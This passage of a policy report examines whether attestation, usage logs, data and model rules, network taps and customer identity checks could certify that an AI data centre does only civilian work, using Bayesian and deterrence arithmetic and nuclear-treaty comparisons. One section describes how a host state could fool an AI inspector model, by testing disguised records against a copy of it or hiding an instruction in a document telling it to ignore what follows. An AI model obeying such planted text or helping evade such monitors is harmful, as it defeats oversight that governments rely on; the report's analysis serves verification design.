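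The designers of FlexHEG, the sealed box with a guarantee processor beside the AI chip, accept most of this. Petrie and colleagues also use the coding example, noting that devices searching a computer system for vulnerabilities cannot determine whether the user means to repair or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that maliciousness usually lies in what people do with a result, not in the computation. They say that a trusted third party could conceivably supply the missing context, but would then hold considerable power over what other people may compute.

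Those passages concern malicious use in general. Military use need not be malicious, but the same reasoning applies, and Aarne and Petrie extend it to a military case. They consider whether a chip could detect that it was operating a military drone and shut itself down. They write that in practice it would be hard for the chip to detect whether it was controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

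The argument can also be put in terms of probability. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular vehicle-finding job is military, which means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid C)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(C)}$$

Here $M$ means that the job is military, $C$ that it is civilian, and $E$ is the attested record. If military and civilian jobs are equally likely to produce this record, the first fraction on the right is 1. The odds then stay at 1 to 4 however well the chip protects its keys, even though the rival has learned exactly what the chip did.

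The second premise is enough to show that attestation cannot certify the purpose of every computation, but not that every computation has both civilian and military uses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why coordination fails in labour markets and AI governance, makes the stronger claim. It describes civilian and military AI research as completely inseparable, and says that restricting one while permitting the other is structurally impossible because the technologies are identical and only the context differs.

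That is a fair description of the coding model and the logistics planner. It fits less well for a network that learns to steer a missile from recordings of its infrared seeker, which has no obvious civilian customer. Petrie and colleagues take a more moderate position. They say FlexHEG can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only where the computations have significant technical differences, and that their proposal rests partly on the hope that researchers will learn to describe those differences.

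### When the data gives the job away

The most promising objections to the argument start from such differences. Some military work involves unusual data, sensors, networks or models, and a device that can detect them does not have to infer anyone's intentions.

Aarne and Petrie's most hopeful example is biological. They suggest that the guarantee processor could run fairly simple detectors that recognise some particularly risky kinds of biological data and block them from being processed. If all ordinary civilian chips had these detectors, anyone who wanted to train a model on such data would have to use a controlled facility. They would also like to build the devices into laboratory equipment, so that a DNA synthesiser, for example, would not make sequences known from extremely dangerous pathogens. A laboratory that handles dangerous data could also use attestation to assure outsiders that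 it was only doing conventional analysis, not training a powerful model. The laboratory would need separate measures to stop the data from leaving the building.

The blocking rule can be applied without determining the user's purpose. A vaccine developer and a weapons developer would both have to go to the controlled facility, where people could ask them what they were doing. In this report's running example, the governments could agree that chips at the site must not process recordings from missile seekers, and the rule would apply equally to an arms maker and a university researcher.

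Such detectors would probably be harder to write for most military data than for pathogens. A program can compare a genetic sequence with a list of sequences of concern, although someone might still disguise it. A satellite image of a missile launcher could be harder to flag, because the launcher resembles a large lorry and the same satellite also photographs fields.

Proving that a model never used forbidden data is a related problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions that attestation might one day establish the absence of a prohibited dataset, but it cites an assessment that such detailed checks are currently impossible unless the verifier sees the customer's code or data. A blacklist of hashes would not be enough, because the host could change every picture's hash by trimming one row of pixels. Petrie and colleagues describe a cruder but stronger method, which is to show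 that all the training data came from known datasets that have already been audited. That might suit the weather service if it trains on public archives, but it would be awkward for the bank, because its payment records change daily and it does not want an auditor to read them.

### Records beyond the chip

Another objection is that the first premise defines the computation too narrowly. A record can cover who asked for a job and where its results went, as well as what happened on the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG devices could log every device they send a model or other result to. They also suggest that operators could prove that a model ran with safeguards against certain uses, such as military use. A chatbot company at the site might put a filter that refuses military requests in front of its model, and attestation could show that the filter examined every request.

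Such a filter would probably stop an officer who asked for a bombing plan, but not one who asked for the quickest route between two map references for eight heavy lorries. The filter can detect the purpose only from the words of the request, so it fails when the user leaves the purpose out.

Documents from outside can sometimes expose a false account. Baker recalls that Syria told nuclear inspectors some suspect material was for hospital radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The inspectors could not have discovered this contradiction by examining the material. Similarly, a customer file or an invoice might expose a front company at the example site, though the host's government may be able to forge both.

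This objection refutes the claim that purpose leaves no evidence, but it relies on evidence that a chip cannot verify, such as a customer's identity. Petrie and colleagues expect inspections, whistleblowers, financial intelligence and other sources to provide the context that separates military from civilian uses. They therefore agree only that hardware alone cannot tell the two apart.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a way for the computation itself to take some account of purpose. A future language model controlling a drone might be able to distinguish attack from defence, and its makers could train it to refuse to attack. The drone's hardware would then prove that it was running this model. Aarne and Petrie count this idea among the most speculative in their paper, and they do not know how to stop an army from replacing the drone's chip with an unrestricted one when war breaks out.

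### What survives

The objections change the first fraction in Bayes' rule, and made-up figures can illustrate by how much. Suppose the attested record of the vehicle-finding job contains only pictures of motorways, and that 90 per cent of civilian traffic projects would have such a record but only 10 per cent of military projects would. The odds that the job is military then fall from 1:4 to 1:36, a probability of just under 3 per cent.

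But the host knows what the rival is looking for. If it can give half of its military projects the same innocent record, perhaps by adding the military pictures later at another site, the probability rises again to about 12 per cent. The evidence is still useful, but its value depends on how hard it is for the host to make military work look civilian. A signature can't show how hard that is, and for the coding model it takes almost no effort.

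The sceptical conclusion therefore holds for general-purpose work, which includes most of what the chatbot companies at the site do. For work with distinctive data or models, attestation can show whether the host followed a specific rule, which is evidence for or against a military purpose.

Even then, exposing a military use is much easier than confirming a civilian one. If the rival finds thousands of labelled missile launchers in a training set, it has strong evidence of military use, which the host will have to explain. Finding none doesn't prove that the use is civilian, because the host's army may only need a model that finds lorries. A certificate of civilian use requires confirming that every job at the site is civilian.

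### Why uranium is easier

Nuclear inspectors also deal with technology that has civilian and military uses. They have had some success, partly because uranium for weapons differs physically from uranium for power stations. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share, typically to between 3 and 5 per cent for power stations and to around 90 per cent for weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* uses this difference to argue that civilian and military uses can be partly separated in nuclear technology but not in AI. Inspectors can measure a sample's enrichment without knowing who owns it or what the owner plans to do.

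According to Baker, centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium also scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect from some distance. He sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Training a model to find missile launchers, for example, leaves no such residue in the data centre.

But inspectors cannot tell a state's intentions from a sample of uranium either. The same centrifuges can make fuel or weapons material, some research reactors use highly enriched uranium, and ordinary reactors produce plutonium, the other main bomb material. Inspectors mostly check how much material a state has, in what form and where, and raise an alarm if some is missing or more enriched than declared. They do not certify its purpose, and can leave that question aside because a uranium bomb needs highly enriched material, most civilian users can do without it, and instruments can measure enrichment.

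No known property of AI separates military from civilian uses in the same way. The amount of computation can be measured, at least roughly, but a public chatbot needs vastly more of it than a network that finds missile launchers, so a limit on operations would stop the chatbot and allow the military network. The presence of weapons data is a better indicator for some image models, but an army can use a coding model or a logistics planner that involves no such data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes computing power as far more dual-use than fissile materials, and more dual-use than even DNA synthesis tools.

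### When rivals manage to limit dual-use technology

Uranium is one of many technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain much of why states have agreed to limit some of these technologies and not others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether its military and civilian versions are developed differently, how armed forces deploy theirs, and how quickly someone can convert one version into the other. When the versions look alike, the verifier needs more intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

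The other is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more integrated the technology is, the more an inspection may give away. A visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but a visit to a drone factory may reveal the weak points of many military drones outside the agreement, as well as commercial trade secrets.

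Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies. Some of these changed over time, which gave them 29 cases. The table shows the four combinations, with an example of each.

| Can outsiders tell the versions apart? | How widely is it in use? | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | Best prospects for agreement | Long-range missiles from the 1970s, which the superpowers limited |
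| Yes | Widely | Agreement possible if inspections are limited or absent | Warships, which the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited without inspections |
| No | Narrowly | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| No | Widely | A "dead zone" where agreements fail | Anti-satellite weapons, after three failed rounds of talks |

A technology can move between these groups, as rockets did. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites. The Americans could now tell them apart, so they stopped demanding inspections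 and reached agreements on the missiles.

Space technology moved the other way. Early satellites did few things and were easy to identify, but by the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with it to sabotage it. The coding model presents the same problem. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that they would not use it as a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove this. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian space systems.

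### Where AI compute belongs

Military AI compute is hard to distinguish from civilian AI compute. A data centre has the same chips, cables and cooling whether its customers are banks or armed forces. As the case of the general model shows, the military version of a model can share almost its entire development with the civilian one, and switching between the two uses requires no new machinery. Deployment may offer some clues, because armed forces often keep secret work on separate networks, but a host that wants to hide military work at a civilian site will avoid using a separate network.

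AI is also spreading through both armies and economies, so it scores high on integration. Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall into the dead zone. They think any signs of military use would lie deep in a system's code, and that states would refuse to show the code for fear of exposing other weapons or products.

This forecast goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's data. They studied weapons and the platforms that carry them, and left out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons, so AI chips would be excluded. They note that most of the excluded technologies would have seemed to support the theory, since these technologies are widely used, have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and are free of international limits. But they also say that states had little to gain from limiting them, so the lack of agreements is weaker evidence for the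 theory than it seems.

Daley is somewhat more hopeful and places the computing power behind the largest models between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial installation that needs electricity, cooling and a concentrated supply chain. Biotechnology is harder to judge from outside, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Daley, however, is considering a different agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. A cluster's visible features help a good deal with that agreement, but they do not help establish what a run is for. The purpose of a run, like that of a fermenter, is hard to judge from outside.

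Attestation could still weaken one of the two obstacles. Vaynman and Volpe assume that a state has to expose its systems to prove anything about them. If hardware or zero-knowledge proofs could confirm compliance without revealing the model or its data, inspections would reveal fewer of the host's secrets, and AI would move closer to nuclear technology in the table. Aarne and Petrie hope for this. Daley cautions that even narrow reports may together reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

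Even if an inspection revealed none of the host's secrets, inspectors would still need something to measure. Nuclear inspections work because inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is. A proof that shows whether the host kept a rule, and nothing else, is only as useful as the rule, and nobody has yet found a rule for AI that separates military from civilian work as well as enrichment does for uranium.

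For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate conduct instead of possession or development. Shaw and colleagues report one such principle from a 2026 conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction: decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control. Aarne and Petrie mention drones that cannot act without human involvement. These rules apply to systems that everyone agrees are military, so verifiers don't have to sort civilian jobs from military ones. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the other side may learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

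## What data, usage logs and customer records reveal about purpose

Governments that cannot measure purpose can still agree on a substitute rule, meaning a checkable rule about data, models, customers or something similar that makes military use less likely. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest a limit on weapons data for frontier models (those trained with large-scale computing) that specialise in military work. They list it under "military limits" and warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

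Their warning applies beyond weapons data, because most verification methods find large uses of compute more easily than small ones. They also point out that a verifier can confirm that a host obeyed a technical rule without knowing whether the rule solves the policy problem. A civilian-use certificate needs a rule that an army cannot easily work around, and the five candidates below differ considerably in how close they come to meeting that requirement.

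| Substitute rule | Evidence the host would have to produce | Who would see the private material |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons data in training | Committed datasets, and proof that training used only those | Screening software on sealed machines |
| Only approved models | Hashes of the weights that each job loaded | Evaluators who test the models before approval |
| No connection to military networks | Cabling plans, a register of permitted connections, tap records | Inspectors at the site |
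| Only identified customers | Identity and ownership records, account logs | The operator and an auditor |
| Screened prompts and outputs | Stored requests and replies | Screening software, and people when it raises an alarm |

### Weapons data

To show that training at the site used no weapons data, the host would commit to its datasets and let the rival check by recomputation that the training runs used them. Software in the auditing environment would then search samples of the data for weapons-related content, such as labelled missile launchers or radar recordings. A pass would mean that the software flagged little or nothing in the samples as weapons data.

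A check that covers most of a model's training data can still miss a lot of text. Baker and colleagues consider a rule about 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data to be within the scope of their methods, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a host could break the stricter rule with little computing. If a company trains a model on a trillion tokens, the other 10 per cent is 100 billion tokens. Checking 99.99 per cent would still leave 100 million tokens unchecked, roughly the text of 750 books, which could include many military field manuals.

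A ban on training data also has no effect on data that a user supplies later. An officer could paste the manual for an enemy radar into a prompt and ask a general model how to avoid detection, and the model could answer without having trained on radar manuals. The ban therefore works best for image and sensor models, which usually have to learn from examples of their targets. But these models are often small enough for an army to train on a few chips somewhere else.

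### Approved models

A list of approved models is probably the easiest of the five rules to check. It would keep a purpose-built targeting model off the site, but officers could still use any general model on the list.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that more computing power lets a country run more AI workers across its economy "and, if needed, the military". A model doing the work of a thousand accountants could be switched to the work of a thousand military staff officers the next day without any change to its hash.

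The list would also take a lot of upkeep. Any update to a model changes its hash, so if 200 companies at the site each updated one model a month, the evaluators would have to approve 2,400 models a year. They could instead approve the training procedure and let the bank retrain its fraud model whenever it likes, but then they would have to check the new data each time.

Baker and colleagues mention encrypting a model's weights so that only chips with the right security features can decrypt them. This would stop the army from copying an approved model and removing its safeguards elsewhere.

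### Military networks

To check compliance with a ban on connections to military networks, inspectors would compare the site's cables with its plans, and network taps at the boundary would record which outside addresses exchange data with the site. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps could help check security rules inside a cluster, and similar devices could monitor its outside links.

The host could hide its customers' addresses by registering only their hashes, but it would have to add a secret random value to each address before hashing it. Without that value, a computer could quickly identify addresses under IPv4, the older internet standard, by hashing all 4.3 billion or so possibilities and comparing the results. The host would reveal the value only if the auditing environment needed to check the entry.

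This rule would work best against time-sensitive military work. Directing air defences or steering drones from the site would need a fast, continuous link to the armed forces, which would be hard to disguise as a hospital's connection. The rule would be much less effective against slower work. Staff could carry a finished targeting model out on a drive, and an intelligence analyst could log in over a commercial internet connection from an office with a civilian address.

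### What a usage log contains

A detailed record of who used which model, and for what, would help show whether several of these rules are being followed. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote AI 2040, published a plan for such records in November 2026. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that leading AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The aim is to allow AI development to be slowed in a way that others can check.

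Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the log would work. Each entry gives the GPU-hours that a job used, the type of chip and the time. The other fields depend on the kind of job:

- **Research and development:** the owner, the code and the datasets, with pointers to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents that the job started.
- **Serving customers:** the customer's API key or login, the model, the tokens, and whether the exchange later feeds into training. An API key is a code that identifies an account to the provider's software.
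- **Inference for the company itself:** much the same fields, plus a pointer to any research jobs it launched.
- **Monitoring:** the owner, the model and the tokens, with a pointer to the workloads under watch.

The inference entries normally also include a full transcript, except for customers with zero data retention arrangements, whose text the provider does not keep.

The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. Any job with that effect counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. The company separately estimates how much compute sat idle, for instance in spare machines or new racks. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers.

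The company would publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. According to Lifland, the auditors have to establish that the compute they can see is allocated as claimed and that the company has no hidden compute. Nuclear safeguards similarly distinguish between correct declarations and complete ones.

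The published report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work. The company would weight the sample by compute, so larger projects would be more likely to appear. If the draws are independent, a project that uses 6 per cent of the compute in this pool has an 84 per cent chance of appearing at least once, while one that uses 0.1 per cent has a 3 per cent chance. Over a year of 26 reports, the smaller project's chance would rise to 54 per cent, but a military team that needed only two weeks to adapt a model would probably never appear.

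### Adding a military category

The proposed categories separate AI research from serving customers, so none of them corresponds to civilian or military work. "Serving customers" could mean serving a hospital or a defence ministry, and "capabilities research" could include work on a better translation model or a better targeting model. The proposal would need considerable changes before a rival could use it for a civilian-use certificate.

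Once the governments had agreed what counts as military, they would need more fields in the log. An API key shows which account made a request, but the auditor would also need to know who owns the account, who that customer is working for and where the results went. For research jobs, the log would need to record which contract or budget paid for the work. Companies have some of this information in their sales and accounting records, but those records may not list a customer's own customers.

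Dean and Larsen concede that nobody can draw a precise line between capabilities work and other research. They argue that the line's exact position matters little as long as a company cannot use the compute on the permitted side to make its AI much more capable, so they count mixed work as capabilities work. The same approach would not work well for military uses. If every job with some military benefit counted as military, the weather forecasts, the logistics planner and the chatbots would all count, and the site would have little civilian work left.

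Training a general model raises an accounting problem too. Suppose a company spends a million chip-hours training one in March, and a defence ministry signs up in June and makes 2 per cent of the requests. The auditor could assign 20,000 of those chip-hours to military use, or all of them, or none. The auditor could apply any of these rules, because the log would show which research job produced the model. But under the first two, the auditor would have to revise the March figures in June, after the rival had accepted them.

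Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false reports carry legal penalties, at first under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later perhaps in their financial disclosures. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to avoid reporting false ones by mistake. They still list deception by executives and conspiracies unknown to the leadership among the remaining risks. Legal penalties would be a much weaker deterrent at the example site, because the government responsible for prosecuting a false report might have ordered it.

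### Six per cent of 10,000 chips

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published it quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

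The estimate assumes that those extra measures are in place, and it concerns AI companies that outsiders audit, not a state hiding work from a rival. It also covers only the error in separating capabilities work from everything else. The error in separating civilian from military work would probably be larger, since the log has no field that shows the difference.

Even if auditors could achieve an error of 6 per cent at the example site, that would equal the work of 600 of its 10,000 chips. Over 90 days, those 600 chips could run for about 1.3 million chip-hours and perform $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, nearly twice the strict threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty.

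Pogorelec's figures for the proof system FlashProve imply that an H100 running a finished model, Llama 4 Maverick, without proofs should handle nearly 8,000 tokens per second, and 600 of them about 4.7 million. At that rate, an intelligence service could process around 400 million intercepted messages a day, at 1,000 tokens each.

Adapting that model for military work might take a tiny part of this capacity. A common rule of thumb is that training needs six operations per token for each active parameter. With Maverick's 17 billion active parameters, the calculation for 100 million tokens is

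$$6 \times (1.7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^8 \approx 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

This is about seven hours of work for one chip at the example site's speed. In practice, the model is too large for a single chip and the work would be less efficient. But even 100 times as many chip-hours would be only 700 of the 1.3 million within the margin of error.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, describes its threshold for remote access as enough computing power to train or run advanced models. Just over 570 of the most powerful chips eligible for case-by-case sale to China would reach that threshold, so an auditor's margin of error at the site could be as large as the amount of computing power that the US government considers significant.

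Larsen and Dean consider capping capabilities work at 15 per cent of a company's compute, and an error of 6 per cent may be tolerable for that purpose. If another 6 per cent escaped the auditors, the true share would be 21 per cent, still far below the 64 per cent in their illustration. A civilian-use certificate leaves no room for such an error, because it sets the military share at zero.

### Screening requests and replies

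Totals in a log are weak evidence of purpose, but users sometimes state their purpose outright in the text of a request. Baker and colleagues note that states could often write safety rules for deployed models as requirements on inputs and outputs, such as filtering certain prompts or checking replies. A rule against military requests could take the same form. The host could run a filter that blocks them immediately, and the rival could later check a sample of stored requests for any the filter missed.

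Ordinary software or an AI inspector (a language model instructed to look for violations) could read the sampled records inside the auditing environment and send out only a short verdict. The host would have to be sure that the verdict could not be used to leak trade secrets, and the rival would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the software or model.

An AI inspector could notice patterns that a keyword filter would miss. A single request to route eight heavy lorries looks innocent, but forty requests from the same account for routes that end near a border, all asking which bridges can carry 60 tonnes, look much less innocent. The inspector could also compare an account's requests with the customer's declared business and flag mismatches, such as a furniture shop asking about the range of a radar. The pointers in Dean and Larsen's log could help it follow a task through all the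 agents and jobs involved.

Screening individual requests would produce many false alarms. Suppose the chatbot companies handle 5 million requests a day, of which 500 serve military ends. If the screening catches half of the military requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian ones, it will flag 250 military requests and about 50,000 civilian ones. Only about one alarm in 200 would be correct, and someone would have to read tens of thousands of private messages a day to find the correct ones.

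Grouping the requests by account would make the military users much easier to spot. If the 500 military requests came from five accounts with 100 each, about half of each account's requests would trigger an alarm, compared with 1 per cent for an ordinary customer. But if the army spread its requests over 500 accounts that civilians also used, the pattern would disappear. This is one reason to combine screening with identity checks, which make it harder to open hundreds of accounts.

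When a user doesn't give the purpose of a request, checking the reply sometimes helps, because a program that uses a security flaw to break into a computer looks different from one that fixes the flaw. But the coding model might only report where the flaw is, and that report would be the same whether the user planned to exploit the flaw or fix it. The army's own programmers could then write the attack elsewhere.

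### An inspector that the host can study

A hostile state has unusual advantages over an AI inspector. It would almost certainly examine a foreign model before letting it read its companies' secrets, so it would probably know how its rival had trained the inspector and might even have a copy of the weights. It also controls the records that the inspector reads. With a copy of the model, it could privately test disguised records and submit only those that fooled the inspector. Someone could also hide an instruction in a document telling the inspector to ignore what follows.

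The rival can reduce these advantages by choosing the sample and some of the inspector's questions only after the host has committed to its records, so that the host cannot tailor a particular record to them. The governments would still have to agree in advance on the kinds of questions the inspector may ask, because even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets if there are enough of them.

Commitments also let the rival re-examine old records with better tools. Suppose the host disguises a military project in 2027 well enough to fool every inspector available at the time. In 2029, the rival brings a more capable one and asks for the same records. The host cannot rewrite them unnoticed, and a cautious host might not want to risk its disguise failing against software that did not exist when it made them.

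The text would take little space to store. At 1,000 tokens per request and about four bytes per token, 5 million requests a day come to 20 gigabytes, or about 7 terabytes a year, which is less than a single checkpoint of one of the largest models. Images and video would take much more, but privacy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than storage.

Hospitals and banks are among the customers most likely to want zero data retention, and a rule that the host must keep their text for years would break the promise that led them to choose that host. If the host deletes the text and keeps only a hash, nobody can inspect the text later. The governments could exempt these customers, but the army would then have a strong reason to work through a hospital. Alternatively, an inspector could read the requests as they arrive and keep only its verdict. This would protect patients better, but the rival could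 not re-examine the requests in 2029.

### What the American rule requires operators to know

Identity checks avoid many of these privacy problems because the operator can do them without reading what customers write. The US rule of November 2026 is an example of such checks in law, and it changed policy considerably. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the US export-control agency concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. A foreign company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore rent them in another country.

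Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must now check whether anyone in China or the other restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, as well as where the customer has its headquarters. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one unit. An operator therefore cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work between two such sites. The control also covers a later change of use, so an operator that starts supplying these customers after its chips have arrived may need a licence.

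The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by citing military and intelligence threats, including better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Yet apart from one exemption, the licence requirement does not depend on whether the customer does any of these things. Using nationality instead may be a sensible way to limit a rival country's total access to computing power, since nationality is easier to establish than purpose. But it would be of little use at the example site, because it could not separate the host country's army, which worries the rival, from its banks and hospitals.

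The exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The agency doesn't consider these to pose the same threat. The type of work matters here, so attestation could help by letting an operator prove that the chips ran a declared recommender program and nothing else. But this still wouldn't show the purpose, because a system that chooses posts for millions of people could also spread the disinformation that the agency is worried about.

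### Known customers, unknown purposes

A customer may also try to stay below a threshold by dividing its work. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist use the term compute structuring for splitting or modifying workloads to avoid regulation. They propose a possible detection method based on what cloud providers could realistically do. Such a method would help the rival link the parts of a divided job, but the rival would still have to find out what the whole job was for. A state could also make the parts harder to link by giving each one to a different front company.

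Even honest intermediaries make it harder to identify the end user. A chatbot company may sell access to a software firm, which builds it into a planning tool and sells that to a consultancy, which works for a defence ministry. The chatbot company's log shows the software firm's API key. Identifying the ministry would require each company in the chain to keep good records and pass them on. If each of the three sellers identifies its own customer correctly nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all three will be correct only about 73 per cent of the time.

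Identity checks also can't distinguish between different kinds of work for the same customer. Suppose a freight company using the site has given the operator its registration papers, a list of its owners and the names of everyone with a login. It delivers food to supermarkets and ammunition to the army, and uses the same model to plan both. The auditor would know who the customer was, but not whether a particular job was for food or ammunition deliveries.

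The operator could require the company to use a separate account for its army contracts. An honest company would probably comply, and the rival could then measure how much computing those contracts used, but a dishonest company could put an army delivery through the supermarket account. If an employee later reported this, the identity records would still be useful, because the auditor could use them to find the account's earlier jobs and compare those with the company's delivery notes.

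## How far a certificate could reassure a rival

No set of accounts, contracts and delivery notes will remove every doubt, so the rival has to decide how much to trust an imperfect certificate. A certificate should lower the rival's suspicion only if a site with hidden military work would be less likely to obtain one than a civilian site.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the rival starts with a 20 per cent belief that the example site hides military work. Honest operators make mistakes in their records, so assume that 95 per cent of civilian sites would pass the checks. If the host's army is good at disguise, and 90 per cent of military sites would pass too, Bayes' rule gives the rival's belief after a pass:

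$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.19$$

The rival has learned almost nothing. If only 10 per cent of military sites would pass, the same calculation gives 2.6 per cent, a large change.

The rival has to estimate for itself how often a dishonest host would pass. Its engineers could act as the host on a test cluster and try to get military jobs past the checks. If they succeed half the time, the rival should probably assume that a state with years to practise would do at least as well. The choice of substitute rule matters too, because an army that can do its work while obeying the rule will pass almost every time, however good the cryptography is.

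How far a pass reassures an official also depends on what the official believed beforehand. One who thinks it 60 per cent likely that the site is military would still put the chance at about 14 per cent after a pass on the stricter test. Two people in the same government could therefore disagree about whether to sign even if they agree on every technical fact.

Repeating a weak check helps less than it seems to. Even if the results were independent, it would take 42 passes in a row on the first test to lower the rival's belief from 20 to about 2.5 per cent, and an honest site would manage that only 12 per cent of the time. The results would not be independent, because a front company that fools the auditors one month will probably fool them the next.

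### A host that has to stay hidden

Checks can also change what the host does. A host that wants a certificate has to look honest, so it cannot simply cut the cables or throw the inspectors out. Cryptographers call such an opponent a covert adversary, meaning one that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Cheating does not pay when

$$p \times L > G$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $L$ the cost of exposure and $G$ the gain from cheating. If a secret targeting programme is worth 10 units to the host and exposure would cost it 40, a 25 per cent chance of detection is the break-even point. If exposure would bring only a diplomatic protest that costs 5, even certain detection would not deter the host.

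*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) works out a fuller version for two countries that agree to hold back AI development. In its numerical example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if the other side catches it advancing in secret. The published figures imply a payoff of about 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches roughly 32 per cent, which is encouragingly low for whoever designs the monitoring.

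However, 68 per cent of attempts would still succeed at that threshold. Deterrence works only if the host values the outcomes as the rival thinks it does. A rival that also wants protection from a reckless or badly informed host needs much faster detection. In the model, the chance of catching a secret advance within a window of length $w$ is $1 - e^{-mw}$, where $m$ is the rate of detection. If the host needs six months to finish a military project, the deterrence threshold corresponds to an average detection time of about 16 months. To limit the chance of success to 5 per cent, the average detection time would have to be about two months.

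Faster detection costs more, and neither country will agree to verification that costs it more than it gains from cooperating. *Agreements Have a Clock* therefore finds an upper limit on useful monitoring as well as a lower one. It also finds that the two countries could still end up racing even when the agreement would be stable.

The theory probably supports limits on frontier AI better than it supports a civilian-use certificate. A country that secretly trains one of the largest models has to hide an enormous project, but adapting an existing model for an army may take only a handful of chips for a few days, so $p$ is small while $G$ may be large.

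### When a check fails

A failure on the stricter test raises the rival's belief that the host is cheating from 20 to 82 per cent, which still leaves almost one chance in five that the host is honest. A failure on the weaker test raises it only to 33 per cent. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. False alarms could be common, since Kimpson's current monitor raised one per chip in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

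The easiest response is to run the check again. If honest failures were independent, a civilian site would fail twice in a row only one time in 400, and a second failure would raise the rival's belief that the site is not civilian to about 99 per cent. But a software bug will produce the same failure every time, so a second failure mostly rules out temporary faults such as a memory error.

After that, somebody has to look at the records. *If you can't trust then verify*, an August 2026 essay that explains Cankaya's network-tap design in plainer terms, suggests two next steps. A neutral third party's computer inside the sealed auditing environment could assess how serious the apparent violation is, or the treaty could require a team of people to come and analyse the data. Each step exposes more of the host's secrets, so the host will want to know in advance where an investigation has to stop.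 Cankaya adds that somebody could trigger faults on purpose to leak information one bit at a time, which is another reason to agree on a normal error rate in advance.

Uppsala University (2026) has published a similar outline for an AI Treaty Organization. Member states would share information, and inspectors would visit sites where continuous monitoring had found anomalies. The outline leaves open how to calibrate the automatic triggers for these inspections, which may be the hardest part. Inspectors would often visit honest sites if the triggers were too sensitive, but a host could cheat undetected if they were not sensitive enough.

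A host can also exploit ordinary losses. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might let some of its chips "go missing" and move them to a secret data centre. The excuse is plausible only if chips regularly go missing for innocent reasons, so better inventories would make cheating harder and reduce false alarms.

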